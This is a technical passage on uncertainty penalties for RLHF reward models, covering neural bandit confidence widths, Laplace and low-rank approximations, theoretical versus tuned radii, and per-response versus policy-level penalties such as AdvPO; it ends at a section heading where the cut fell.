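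If E stays bounded and m is at least T³, the second term is also of order √T. But for the 15,000 rounds in their experiments, T³ is about 3.4 trillion units per layer, and they used 2,000. With 2,000 units, T · m^(−1/6) is about 4,200, while √T is 122. Halving the second term takes 64 times as many units. A bounded E is also a strong assumption, because r̃ includes predictions from the first rounds, when the network has barely trained, and E grows with the number of inputs unless the errors shrink quickly.

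Neural-LinUCB has a fixed dimension d, but its guarantee includes a term for how well the network fits the reward. NeuralUCB has no such term because its gradient features can fit any rewards on the inputs it receives. Its bound depends instead on the effective dimension d̃, which Xu and colleagues point out can grow in proportion to TK.

Xu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three of the same datasets, with 10 repetitions. Neural-LinUCB had consistently lower regret than NeuralUCB and also lower regret than the original neural-linear method. It was faster as well:

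| Dataset | Input attributes | Options | NeuralUCB | Neural-LinUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 9 | 7 | 19,028 s | 783 s |
| Magic | 11 | 2 | 18,579 s | 7,263 s |
| Covertype | 54 | 7 | 11,941 s | 3,443 s |

The regret results do not show that embeddings are better features than gradients. NeuralUCB's full matrix did not fit in memory, so it used only the diagonal, while Neural-LinUCB used its full matrix. Xu and colleagues say this approximation may partly explain NeuralUCB's higher regret. They also gave all algorithms the same radius of 0.02, although gradients and embeddings have different lengths and so produce widths on different scales.

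### Approximating a matrix that does not fit in memory

Memory is a problem even for networks much smaller than a language model. Zhou and colleagues' network for MNIST has 7,840 inputs and 100 hidden units, which gives about 784,000 weights. The full gradient matrix would take 2.5 terabytes, so they too kept only its diagonal for the real datasets.

A diagonal matrix cannot represent correlations between features. Suppose λ = 1 and the training data contain the feature vector (1, 1) 100 times. M then has 101 on the diagonal and 100 off the diagonal. A developer can invert the diagonal of M, as Zhou and colleagues do, or keep the diagonal of M⁻¹.

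| Matrix used | Width of (1,1), seen 100 times | Width of (1,−1), never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Full M | 0.100 | 1.414 |
| Inverse of the diagonal of M | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Diagonal of M⁻¹ | 1.002 | 1.002 |

Both approximations give the two features equal widths. Inverting the diagonal of M makes the unfamiliar feature look almost as certain as the familiar one, while keeping the diagonal of M⁻¹ makes the familiar feature look almost as uncertain as the unfamiliar one.

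Riquelme and colleagues compared the full matrix with two diagonal approximations on linear bandits. On Statlog, regret was 7.6% of that from random choice with the full matrix, 7.5% with the inverted diagonal of M, and 51.3% with the diagonal of M⁻¹. On Covertype, the figures were 34.4%, 34.4% and 95.5%. The algorithm did badly with the diagonal of M⁻¹ because it explored in too many dimensions at once and kept acting on implausible models.

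This favourable result for the diagonal of M may not carry over to a penalty. A width that is too small makes a bandit learner explore too little, but in a penalty it leaves the scores of poorly covered responses almost unchanged, and policy training searches for responses with high scores. In the example, (1,−1) would receive only a tenth of the penalty it should.

Low-rank approximations keep the k directions in which the training features are strongest and replace M with λI plus those k components. For the adapters in the first table, k = 10 takes 168 megabytes. Discarding the evidence in weaker directions makes the width there too large. If the data add 4 to M in a discarded direction and λ = 1, the width of a unit vector in that direction rises from 0.447 to 1. For a penalty, a width that is too large is safer than one that is too small. The approximation never makes the width too small,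 provided the developer keeps the λI term in the discarded directions. Projecting every feature vector onto the k strongest directions instead gives a width of zero to every discarded direction, including those without any data.

Laplace methods often use another approximation, called Kronecker factoring. The gradient for one weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and a backpropagated signal. Kronecker factoring treats the inputs and signals as statistically independent and stores one matrix for the inputs and one for the signals. For an adapter matrix of 8 by 4,096, this reduces storage from 4.3 gigabytes to 67 megabytes. When applied layer by layer, the approximation also ignores all correlations between layers.

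There is also an exact alternative when the number of comparisons n is much smaller than the number of features. If Z has the n training differences as its rows, then

w(v)² = (‖v‖² − (Zv)ᵀ(λI + ZZᵀ)⁻¹Zv)/λ

The matrix to invert is now n by n and takes 14 gigabytes for n = 60,000 comparisons. The developer also has to store the training gradients, which take about 1 terabyte for the adapters and 1,700 terabytes for all seven billion weights. Computing exact widths is therefore possible for the adapters, though it takes a lot of storage, but is still impractical for the full gradients.

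### Neural-linear methods on bandit problems

Riquelme and colleagues compared neural-linear methods with a wide range of approximate Bayesian networks. All networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. The neural-linear version fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the last hidden layer, updated the regression after every observation and retrained the network every 20 rounds. It chose actions by Thompson sampling, which samples a weight vector from the posterior and takes the best action under that vector.

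The table shows regret as a percentage of the regret of random choice, averaged over 50 runs with untuned settings. The mean rank covers a larger suite of problems, and lower is better.

| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Network without uncertainty | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
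| Ensemble on resampled data | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
| Variational posterior over all weights | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |
| Bayesian linear model on raw inputs | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |

Neural-linear exploration improved on the plain network on three of the five datasets shown. The variational method, which places a distribution over every weight, did far worse. Riquelme and colleagues attribute this to slow convergence, because the algorithm has to act before its uncertainty estimates have settled, whereas the linear regression has an exact solution at every step. A finished reward model with a fixed dataset can wait for its estimates to converge, so the result is weaker evidence against modelling all of its weights. The linear model on raw inputs had the best mean rank, which suggests that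 several of these problems hardly needed learned features.

A synthetic problem called the wheel bandit tests exploration more directly. One safe action gives an average reward of 1.2 everywhere in the input space. In a thin outer ring of that space, one of the other four actions gives 50, but elsewhere those four give 1. A learner that rarely tries them can miss the large reward. The neural-linear method had just over a tenth of the regret of the plain network and of variants with dropout or resampled ensembles. Riquelme and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members mostly made similar predictions and so kept choosing the safe action.

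### Gradient features for preference data

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai et al., 2024) extends NeuralUCB to pairwise comparisons. Its features are the differences between the network's gradients for two options, and the network trains on the Bradley–Terry loss. In each round, the algorithm first picks the option with the highest predicted reward. To pick the second, it adds a bonus to each option's predicted reward based on the confidence width computed from the difference between that option's gradient and the first's. The two options therefore tend to be promising but dissimilar.

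Their main theorem bounds the error in the predicted reward difference between any two options by a radius times this width, plus a term that approaches zero as the number of units per layer grows. Like the widths in the six-step procedure above, the bound applies only to differences. As in Zhu and colleagues' bound, the radius includes the inverse of the sigmoid's slope at the largest reward gap. Verma and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, so the largest gap is 2 and this factor is at most about 9.5. Their effective dimension is larger than NeuralUCB's because it sums over all pairs of options, and this weakens their regret bound.

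The experiments used two synthetic reward functions, with five-dimensional inputs, five options and networks of 50 units per layer. Over 20 runs, the algorithm had lower regret than three linear dueling-bandit methods, which could not represent the rewards. None of the baselines used learned last-layer features, so the experiments do not show whether the full gradient improves on them. Verma and colleagues propose their theorem as a guarantee for reward models in RLHF and their algorithm as a way to choose response pairs for annotators, but they did not test the algorithm on a language model. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) develops the idea of choosing response pairs into an algorithm that also selects the prompt.

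### Laplace approximation on adapter weights

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied adapter gradients to language reward models. They first train a reward model with LoRA in the usual way, then apply the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights instead of the head. Linearising the reward around the trained weights gives each response a variance

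Λ = gᵀH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights and H is now the Hessian for those weights. This is the squared elliptical width with adapter gradients in place of embeddings. The approximation is local: it describes small changes to the trained adapters and cannot represent a different solution that training might have reached from another seed.

Yang and colleagues tried two penalized rewards, r − k√Λ and r − kΛ, where Λ is the variance of a single response's reward. The first has the form of a confidence bound. The second penalizes a response less than the first when its standard deviation is below 1, and more when it is above 1. Because Λ is the variance for a single response, both penalties also include uncertainty about the constant that all responses to a prompt share.

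The experiment measured overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold reward came from a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Yang and colleagues used this model to label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, then trained a 70-million-parameter proxy model on those labels with rank-8 adapters. They sampled 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 test prompts. Choosing the best of all 12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 8.4 from the original policy.

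Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. The Laplace penalty reduced this decline, and its effect on the proxy score grew with the KL divergence, as expected if heavily optimised responses are more uncertain. The variance and standard-deviation penalties performed about equally well for k from 1 to 10, with perhaps a slight advantage for variance at low KL divergence. With larger k, the standard-deviation penalty deteriorated more.

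An ensemble of reward models also clearly outperformed the single model without a penalty, and adding Laplace penalties improved the ensemble further. To combine the variances, Yang and colleagues assume that the members' errors are independent. Under this assumption, averaging five equally uncertain members reduces the standard deviation by 55% compared with one member. The true reduction is probably smaller, because members with the same pretraining make correlated errors.

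The paper presents its results as curves for one small proxy model. Its conclusion claims a similar benefit in reinforcement learning, but the reported experiments with the penalty cover only best-of-n sampling. The paper also doesn't test a Laplace approximation on the head alone, so the experiment supports penalising uncertain responses but doesn't show that adapter gradients work better than embeddings for this purpose.

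### Evidence on which features to choose

The closest comparison in language reward models involves ensembles. In experiments from *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), as summarised by Yang and colleagues, ensembles of LoRA adapters helped best-of-n sampling about as much as ensembles of full models, but ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little.

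This suggests that much of the useful uncertainty is in the layers below the head, but it is weak evidence against the last-layer elliptical width. With fixed embeddings and a ridge term, the Bradley–Terry loss has a single minimum, so linear heads trained on the same data end up nearly identical even when the data leave their weights uncertain. The elliptical width does not depend on disagreement between heads, so it remains large in directions without data even when they all agree.

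*RewardUQ* brings more recent methods into one framework. Besides uncertainty from the head, it includes an ensemble whose members each have their own adapter and linear head, and a method that applies random dropout masks to the final embedding. The adapter ensemble captures some uncertainty about the features, but through separate training runs instead of gradients. If it performs differently from a last-layer width, the cause could therefore be the features or the way each method estimates uncertainty.

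The extra time and memory that adapters need are becoming less of an argument against them. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over adapter weights during training, which takes 1.23 times the training time of ordinary LoRA and almost no additional memory. A standard ensemble in the same comparison takes three times as much of both. These figures are for general language models, and estimating the uncertainty of an answer still requires several samples of the weights. A Laplace width on adapters needs only one gradient per response, but computing it requires a backward pass through the network, which the last-layer width avoids.

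None of these studies computes both last-layer and adapter-gradient widths for the same language reward model and tests which better predicts its errors. The test would be feasible on a small model. A model with 512-unit hidden layers and rank-8 adapters on one square matrix in each of six layers has 49,152 adapter weights. The full matrix for these weights takes 9.7 gigabytes, so neither width would need a diagonal or low-rank approximation.

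## Setting the radius: theoretical values and tuned ones

The width w shows which responses the training data covers poorly, and the radius ρ converts w into an error in units of reward. Theoretical values of ρ are much larger than those used in practice. With embeddings of length 4,096, proven radii for preference data range from the hundreds to the hundreds of thousands, while experiments with neural networks have used values from 0.02 to about 4.

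### The radius for numerical rewards

When the learner observes numerical rewards, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' self-normalised bound gives

ρ = ν√(log(det M / det λI) + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√λ

Here ν is the scale of the noise (its standard deviation, if the noise is Gaussian), B is an upper limit on the length of the true head, and δ is the probability that the ellipsoid misses the true head. The last term accounts for ridge regression shrinking the estimate towards zero. The log-determinant grows with the data, since a direction in which the data adds μ to M contributes log(1 + μ/λ).

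In the two-axis example with M = diag(100, 4) and λ = 1, the log-determinant is log 400 = 5.99, so δ = 0.05 gives a usable radius of 3.5ν + B. With d = 4,096 and 60,000 unit-length features spread evenly over all directions, the log-determinant is about 11,270 and the radius grows to 106ν + B, almost entirely because of the higher dimension.

The radius that Zhou and colleagues prove for NeuralUCB is this formula with corrections for the network's finite width. For one hidden layer of 100 units after 10,000 rounds, with λ = 1 and every unspecified constant set to 1, the corrections raise the radius to about 10¹⁴, which is why their experiments used a tuned constant instead.

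### The radius for comparisons

For preference data, Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum-likelihood head. Their lemma uses a matrix averaged over the n comparisons. Multiplying the radius by √n converts it to the summed matrix M, and with λ also in the summed convention it becomes

ρ = C√((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²)

where C is a constant that they leave unspecified. The number of comparisons has dropped out, so more data improves the bound only by shrinking the width.

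The curvature constant γ is again the slope of the sigmoid at the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. When that slope is small, a small error in the estimated win probability corresponds to a large error in the reward.

The lemma gives γ = 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), where L is the maximum length of an embedding. This is the slope at a gap of LB. However, a gap depends on the difference between two embeddings, which can be 2L long, so it can reach 2LB. The proof of the lemma does use 2LB, and so does Zhu and colleagues' theorem for rankings split into pairs, which covers the same case when each ranking has two responses. The formula in the lemma therefore appears to be a slip, and it matters because γ shrinks exponentially. With d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, and leaving out the small ridge term, the radii are:

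| LB | Radius with γ as the lemma states it | Radius with γ from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 C | 610 C |
| 2 | 610 C | 3,625 C |
| 5 | 9,630 C | 1.41 million C |

The same correction raises the λ of about 106,000 computed earlier from their formula to about 372,000.

A developer who can justify a smaller upper limit G on reward gaps may use the slope at G instead. The limit must also hold for the unknown true head, so the largest gap the trained model predicts is not enough to justify it.

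Following the proof with explicit constants, and tightening two of its steps, gives a value for C. This is a new calculation, not a published result:

ρ = (1/2γ)√(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2B√λ

With L = B = λ = 1, the radius is 315, so C is about one half. If 60,000 comparisons with unit-length differences cover all 4,096 directions evenly, a unit vector has a width of 0.25 and an error bar of 80, although the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 2. Bringing the error bar below 2 would take about 100 million such comparisons.

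The bound is tighter if the data lies in few directions, as Zhu and colleagues expect for meaningful prompts and responses. The proof uses d only as an upper limit on the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over all directions, where μ is again the amount the data adds in each direction. If that sum is 100, using it in place of d reduces the radius from 315 to about 58.

The choice of δ has little effect in comparison, since lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 raises √(d + log(1/δ)) only from 64.02 to 64.05. The way the developer collected the data has a larger effect. The lemma assumes the list of comparisons was fixed before annotators answered, and in that case the noise contributes 33 to the radius before division by γ. If earlier answers influenced which pairs came next, the self-normalised bound applies instead, and the noise contributes 53 with ν = ½ for yes-or-no labels.

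Part of the theoretical radius also comes from the method of proof. For full rankings of K responses, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with an extra factor of K² in the radius and γ = exp(−4LB). With K = 4 and LB = 1, this gives about 56,000 C. Splitting the same rankings into pairs gives 610 C, even though the full-ranking estimator makes better use of large datasets. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of full rankings is loose.

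### Tighter confidence sets for logistic models

The factor 1/γ arises because the proof assigns every comparison the smallest possible slope. The weighted Hessian H uses the actual slopes. Logistic-bandit theory combines H with self-concordance, a property of the sigmoid that means its slope changes by at most a factor of e when the gap changes by 1. The average slope between the true gap and an estimate that is off by D is therefore at least the true slope divided by 1 + D.

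Applying this to the same maximum-likelihood head gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_H ≤ (1 + D)·N + 2B√λ

where the left side measures the error with H (using the true slopes), D is the largest error in any training gap, and N is the size of the label noise measured with H⁻¹. The expected value of N² is at most d, because the variance of each label equals the slope that H assigns to it. The typical size of N is therefore at most 64 for d = 4,096, whatever γ is. D is at most 4LB, so the exponential dependence on LB becomes linear.

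The next table compares the resulting error bars as multiples of the unweighted width w. It leaves out the ridge term and assumes that most training gaps are small, so most slopes are near 0.25 and the weighted width is about 2w. The weighted rows use the typical size of the noise, so their error bars would be somewhat wider with a 95% guarantee.

| Confidence set | LB = 1 | LB = 5 |
|---|---|---|
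| Unweighted, smallest possible slope | 313 w | 724,000 w |
| Weighted, D = 4LB | 640 w | 2,688 w |
| Weighted, D close to 0 | 128 w | 128 w |

For LB = 5, the weighted set makes the error bar about 270 times smaller. For LB = 1, it gives no improvement unless the model already predicts the training gaps well. Even in the best case, the radius is far larger than those experimenters use, because it still contains the factor √d.

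The bound needs that factor to cover all responses simultaneously. If the posterior over heads is Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, an error bar of 1.96 standard deviations covers the reward difference of one pair chosen in advance with 95% probability. An ellipsoid that contains 95% of the heads needs a radius of 65. For policy training, 1.96 is too small because the policy is optimised towards responses that the reward model overrates, and 65 is too large because the policy can't reach every direction of embedding space. The right value lies between them and depends on how hard the optimiser searches, which neither formula takes into account.

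### Radii used in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tune the radius of AdvPO, their policy-training algorithm, by trying squared values of 1, 5, 10 and 15, which correspond to radii from 1 to about 3.9. For each value, they train a policy and track the average uncertainty of each batch. Every 100 steps, they also generate responses to validation prompts, record the average reward and keep the checkpoint where it is highest. They pick the radius for which uncertainty levels off late in training and the best checkpoint has the highest validation reward.

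They describe this as a substitute for choosing δ, since a smaller δ implies a larger radius. But their range is far too wide to come from changing δ alone. Under the formula for comparisons with d = 4,096, raising the squared radius 15-fold from its value at δ = 0.05 would require a δ of about e^(−57,000). Their tuning adjusts the scale of the whole bound, including its unspecified constant and its dependence on the dimension.

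The radii in the tables aren't directly comparable with this range or with the 0.02 that Xu and colleagues used for bandits. Averaging the matrix over 60,000 comparisons instead of summing it turns 610 C into 2.5 C but leaves the error bars unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use a summed matrix, but they build it from individual embeddings instead of differences, which can make their widths far smaller. They also apply the radius to the policy's average embedding. The width of an average is at most the average of the widths, so the same radius produces a milder penalty than it would response by response. They rescale the penalised reward during training to keep it on its original scale, which changes its weight relative to the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues' bandit rewards were in different units.

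A tuned radius has no known coverage probability, so guarantees that require the ellipsoid to contain the true head no longer apply. Changing the radius multiplies every response's width by the same number, which preserves the order of the widths but can change the order of the penalised scores. In the earlier example, the vertical option (estimated reward 0.8, width 0.5) scores higher than the horizontal one (0.5 and 0.1) only when the radius is below 0.75. At the theoretical radius of 315, a difference of 0.01 in width outweighs a difference of 3 in reward, so the policy would do little except imitate the reference responses.

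### Setting the penalty from the KL coefficient

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding tuning by subtracting a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. The multiple comes from the KL coefficient β, which the developer has already chosen.

Their derivation gives each response a distribution p over possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The penalised reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

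min over Q of [average reward under Q + β·KL(Q‖p)] = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the expectation on the right is over p. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by σ²/β and leave the variance alone. This costs σ²/(2β), so the total is

μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β)

For a last-layer posterior, σ is the elliptical width w. With β = 0.05, the value Zhang and colleagues used when training on human preferences, the penalty is 10w². A width of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1, the same as with a radius of 1, while a width of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2.5, the same as with a radius of 5. The rule therefore penalizes very uncertain responses much more than a fixed radius does. Yang and colleagues used coefficients from 1 to 10 for the variance penalty in best-of-n sampling, which correspond to β from 0.5 down to 0.05.

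Penalising the variance is also less sensitive to a missing reference. A component shared by all responses to a prompt adds the same constant to each variance, provided M has no cross terms between that component and the rest, and this constant doesn't affect the optimal policy. In the earlier example of two responses, the shared component turned widths of 0.1 and 1 into 10.00 and 10.05. The variances are 100.01 and 101, which differ by 0.99, as they would without the shared component.

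The rule still leaves a choice of how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's coefficient equal to the policy's KL coefficient for simplicity, but they say the two play different roles. They also allow a factor c between them, which makes the penalty σ²/(2cβ) and leaves c to tune. The sign of the adjustment is also a choice. Their parallel derivation, which treats the policy as the result of Bayesian inference, adds σ²/(2β) to the reward, while averaging the usual objective over the posterior gives μ with no adjustment. The penalty therefore comes from the decision to guard against a bad case.

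With the coefficient fixed, the penalty is wrong by the same factor as σ². This is why Hahami and colleagues call calibration essential and suggest that a tuned coefficient may have been compensating for miscalibrated variances. The unweighted matrix causes such an error. If most training gaps are small, the variance it gives in well-covered directions is about a quarter of the variance from H, so the penalty there is four times too small. A developer who adopts the rule should use the weighted Hessian. Hahami and colleagues also note that ordinary preference labels don't record how strongly annotators agreed, since a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same label. They recommend training on graded confidence where it is available.

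The Gaussian assumption matters most when β is small. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a reward of 1 and the other two give it 0. With β = 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.08, while the Gaussian version gives −0.98, well below every member's estimate. The last-layer posterior avoids this mismatch only because the Laplace approximation makes it Gaussian. The paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that its default coefficient produces better policies than a tuned one.

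### A tuning procedure

*RewardUQ* selects hyperparameters using held-out comparisons, which takes much less compute than policy training. It groups similar bounds on the preference probability and checks them against the observed preferences. It requires an average calibration error of at most 0.05 for the predictions and 0.01 for the bounds. The test of the bounds counts only violations, so a large enough radius always passes. *RewardUQ* therefore also computes a ranking score that increases with confident correct predictions and decreases with confident wrong ones, where a prediction is confident if the two intervals do not overlap.

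Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. With a radius of zero, every prediction is confident and the score is 0.40. If a moderate radius leaves 50% of all pairs confidently correct and 4% confidently wrong, the score rises to 0.48. If the radius is so large that every pair's intervals overlap, the score is 0. Maximizing the score can therefore select an intermediate radius.

A developer can combine this test with Zhang and colleagues' monitoring of uncertainty:

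1. Fix the matrix, λ and the reference responses, because changing any of them changes the scale of the width.
2. Set aside human comparisons that played no part in training the reward model. Include pairs from a policy trained without a penalty, since ordinary held-out pairs resemble the training data too closely.
3. For each pair, compute the predicted gap θ̂·z and the width w(z). Try radii from zero up to the point where ρ·w(z) exceeds the size of the gap for nearly every pair.
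4. For each radius, compare the bounds σ(θ̂·z ± ρ·w(z)) with the labels. Drop radii whose bounds fail, and rank the others by confident correct and confident wrong predictions.
5. Rescore a stored pool of responses with the best few radii. The rewards and widths stay the same, so one pool serves all of them. Keep two or three radii that select noticeably different responses.
6. Train a policy with each of these radii and log the proxy reward, the KL divergence and the average width. Discard runs in which the width keeps climbing.
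7. Have people compare responses from the remaining policies on new prompts, and choose the radius that wins.

Steps 3 to 5 save a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues report that one policy-training run took roughly two days on eight A100 GPUs, so trying their four radii one after another would take about eight days.

The last step uses human judgements because the proxy reward favours the smallest radius. Let R be a policy's average proxy reward minus its KL cost, and U its average width. If policies 1 and 2 are the best ones for radii ρ₁ < ρ₂, then

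R₁ − ρ₁U₁ ≥ R₂ − ρ₁U₂ and R₂ − ρ₂U₂ ≥ R₁ − ρ₂U₁

Adding the two inequalities gives U₁ ≥ U₂, and the left one then gives R₁ ≥ R₂. With exact optimisation, a larger radius therefore cannot improve R, however much it improves the gold reward. Choosing the radius to maximise R would undo the penalty. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward similarly biases selection towards overoptimised policies.

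Zhang and colleagues do not specify which reward model computes their validation reward. In their experiments on human preferences, it was probably the proxy, because there was no gold reward model. If so, their requirement that uncertainty level off would be the main safeguard against choosing too small a radius. That safeguard fails where the width is small but the error is large, for example when the policy exploits a flaw in a direction that the training data covers well.

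Evaluating policies with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons costs less than using people, but the second model may share the first one's mistakes if both start from the same pretrained model. Human comparisons have sampling error instead. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish radii that produce clearly different policies, but not neighbouring values on a fine grid.

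## Applying the penalty to response selection and policy training

After choosing a matrix and a radius, a developer can apply the bound to each response separately or to the policy as a whole. A per-response penalty subtracts ρ·w from each response's reward. A policy-level penalty scores every response with the same head, the one in the ellipsoid that gives the policy the lowest average reward.

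### Subtracting the width from each reward

In best-of-n sampling, the developer keeps the response with the highest penalised score, r − ρ·w. Suppose a prompt has three candidates:

| Response | Reward | Width | Score at ρ = 1 | Score at ρ = 2 | Score at ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.45 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 0.35 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 1.55 |

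B's reward is 0.6 higher than A's and its width is 0.35 larger, so B wins until ρ passes 0.6/0.35 ≈ 1.71. A then wins until ρ passes 4. Beyond that, C, which has the smallest width and the lowest reward, wins.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply this rule to pools of up to 128 responses. Their matrix is the weighted Hessian with an extra factor for each annotator's reliability, which they estimate from details such as age and familiarity with language models. Doubling an annotator's reliability makes a comparison between evenly matched responses count four times as much. The penalty slightly raised the gold reward at all five pool sizes tested. They compute each width without a reference, which makes the penalties more similar, so the experiment may understate how much the method helps.

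Other measures of uncertainty fit into the same rule. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's hidden features on ordinary responses, then subtract a multiple of the network's squared error on each candidate from that candidate's reward. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 512 answers per problem. Picking by reward alone gave 71.5% correct answers, adding the penalty gave 81.1%, and picking by smallest error alone gave 80.3%. On the harder reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, smallest error alone did best, with 22.1% correct against 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for reward alone. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding unusual answers. Doing so helps when the reward model is poor, but these results are weak evidence on how to weigh a good reward model's score against its uncertainty.

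The per-response penalty needs no new training algorithm either. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, accepts any number as the reward for a finished response, so the developer passes it r − ρ·w. In the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, the factor exp(r/β) becomes exp((r − ρ·w)/β), as Xiong, Dong and colleagues show in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). If A and B start out equally likely and β = 0.05, B ends up 148 times as likely as A when ρ = 1, and A ends up 7 times as likely as B when ρ = 2. The two remain equally likely at ρ = 1.71 whatever β is, but a smaller β makes the preference shift more abruptly from B to A as ρ passes that value.

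### One worst-case head for the whole policy

AdvPO, the algorithm whose tuning the previous section described, uses the policy-level penalty. Let g be the mean embedding of the policy's responses minus the mean embedding of the reference responses, with both means taken over all prompts. Under a head θ, the policy's average reward exceeds that of the references by θ·g. Zhang and colleagues train the policy to maximise

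min over θ in the ellipsoid of θ·g, minus β·KL

The KL term does not depend on θ, so only θ·g matters for the minimum. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound for a single response applies to g as well, so the lowest value of θ·g in the ellipsoid is θ̂·g − ρ·w(g). The worst head, which reaches this value, is

θ̂ − (ρ/w(g))·M⁻¹g

The worst-case parameter vector, θ̂ − ρ·M⁻¹g/w(g), lies on the edge of the ellipsoid. Its inner product with g is θ̂·g − ρ·gᵀM⁻¹g/w(g), which simplifies to θ̂·g − ρ·w(g) because w(g)² = gᵀM⁻¹g. The policy's objective becomes θ̂·g − ρ·w(g) − β·KL. Zhang and colleagues get the same solution with a Lagrange multiplier.

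With M = diag(101, 5), θ̂ = (1,1), ρ = 1 and g = (0.5, 0.5), the width of g is 0.229 and the worst head is (0.978, 0.563). Compared with θ̂, this head has slightly less weight in the well-covered first direction and almost half less in the second, which lowers the policy's average gain from 1 to 0.771. A response displaced from the reference by (0,1) loses 0.437 in reward, while one displaced by (0,−1) gains 0.437, although both have the same width. So AdvPO lowers the reward of responses that push the policy further in its current uncertain direction and raises the reward of responses that pull it back.

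For each training batch, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Generate responses and record their embeddings, along with those of the reference responses.
2. Average the differences to estimate g.
3. Compute M⁻¹g and w(g) = √(gᵀM⁻¹g).
4. Give PPO the reward r(x,y) − (ρ/w(g))·e(x,y)ᵀM⁻¹g for each response.
5. Update the policy and start again, because a new policy has a new g and a new worst head.

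Holding the worst head fixed during one update gives the correct gradient, because a small change in the minimiser has no first-order effect on the minimum.

Step 2 overestimates w(g)² by W²/N on average, where N is the batch size and W is the root-mean-square width of individual displacements around their mean. With W = 0.447 and Zhang and colleagues' batch size of 64, a policy whose true g is zero would still appear to have a width of about 0.056. With a single response per batch, the policy-level penalty becomes the per-response penalty.

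### Why the policy-level penalty is never the larger one

The width w(v) is the length of the vector M^(−½)v, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If the policy produces displacement vᵢ from the reference with probability pᵢ, then g = Σ pᵢvᵢ and

w(g) = w(Σ pᵢvᵢ) ≤ Σ w(pᵢvᵢ) = Σ pᵢ·w(vᵢ)

If both penalties use the same reference, multiplying by ρ shows that the policy-level penalty is at most the average per-response penalty. The two are equal only if all the displacements point the same way. Xiong et al. and Zhang et al. both prove this inequality.

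The per-response penalty can exceed the policy-level penalty because it is computed with a separate worst-case head for each response, although there is only one true head. With M = diag(101, 5), suppose the policy gives two responses equally often, one displaced by (0,1) and the other by (0,−1). Each has a width of 0.447, so the per-response penalty is 0.447ρ for both. Their mean displacement is zero, so the policy-level penalty is also zero.

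This cancellation is valid if the reward is linear in fixed features. If the estimated head is wrong by t in the second coordinate, the reward model overrates one response by t and underrates the other by t, so the average is correct. Best-of-n sampling for a single prompt outputs only one response, so there is nothing to average and the two penalties are equal.

If the reward is not linear, the cancellation is unsafe. Suppose the second coordinate measures length and people dislike both very long and very short answers, so the true reward of either is 0.5 below that of the reference. The policy then loses 0.5 on average, but a linear head predicts no loss and the policy-level penalty is zero. The per-response penalty does discourage both responses, but only because the data happens to cover that direction poorly. Neither penalty is a valid bound on this kind of error.

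Averaging over prompts has a drawback even when the reward is linear. A policy could give overlong answers to medical questions and curt ones to legal questions, with displacements that cancel. Its average reward would be certain, but the people asking one of the two kinds of question would be getting bad answers. A compromise, which neither paper tests, is to compute the mean displacement for each prompt separately and average the widths of those means. By the same inequality, this penalty lies between the other two. It prevents errors on different prompts from canceling, but requires several responses per prompt. A developer who stays with AdvPO can at least log the average per-response width next to w(g). If the per-response width rises while w(g) stays flat, the policy is moving into poorly covered regions in opposite directions.

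Xiong and colleagues considered the per-response penalty the more practical of the two because it fits into existing algorithms. AdvPO's closed form removes much of that advantage, since the worst-case head also assigns a reward to each response.

### What the reference responses do

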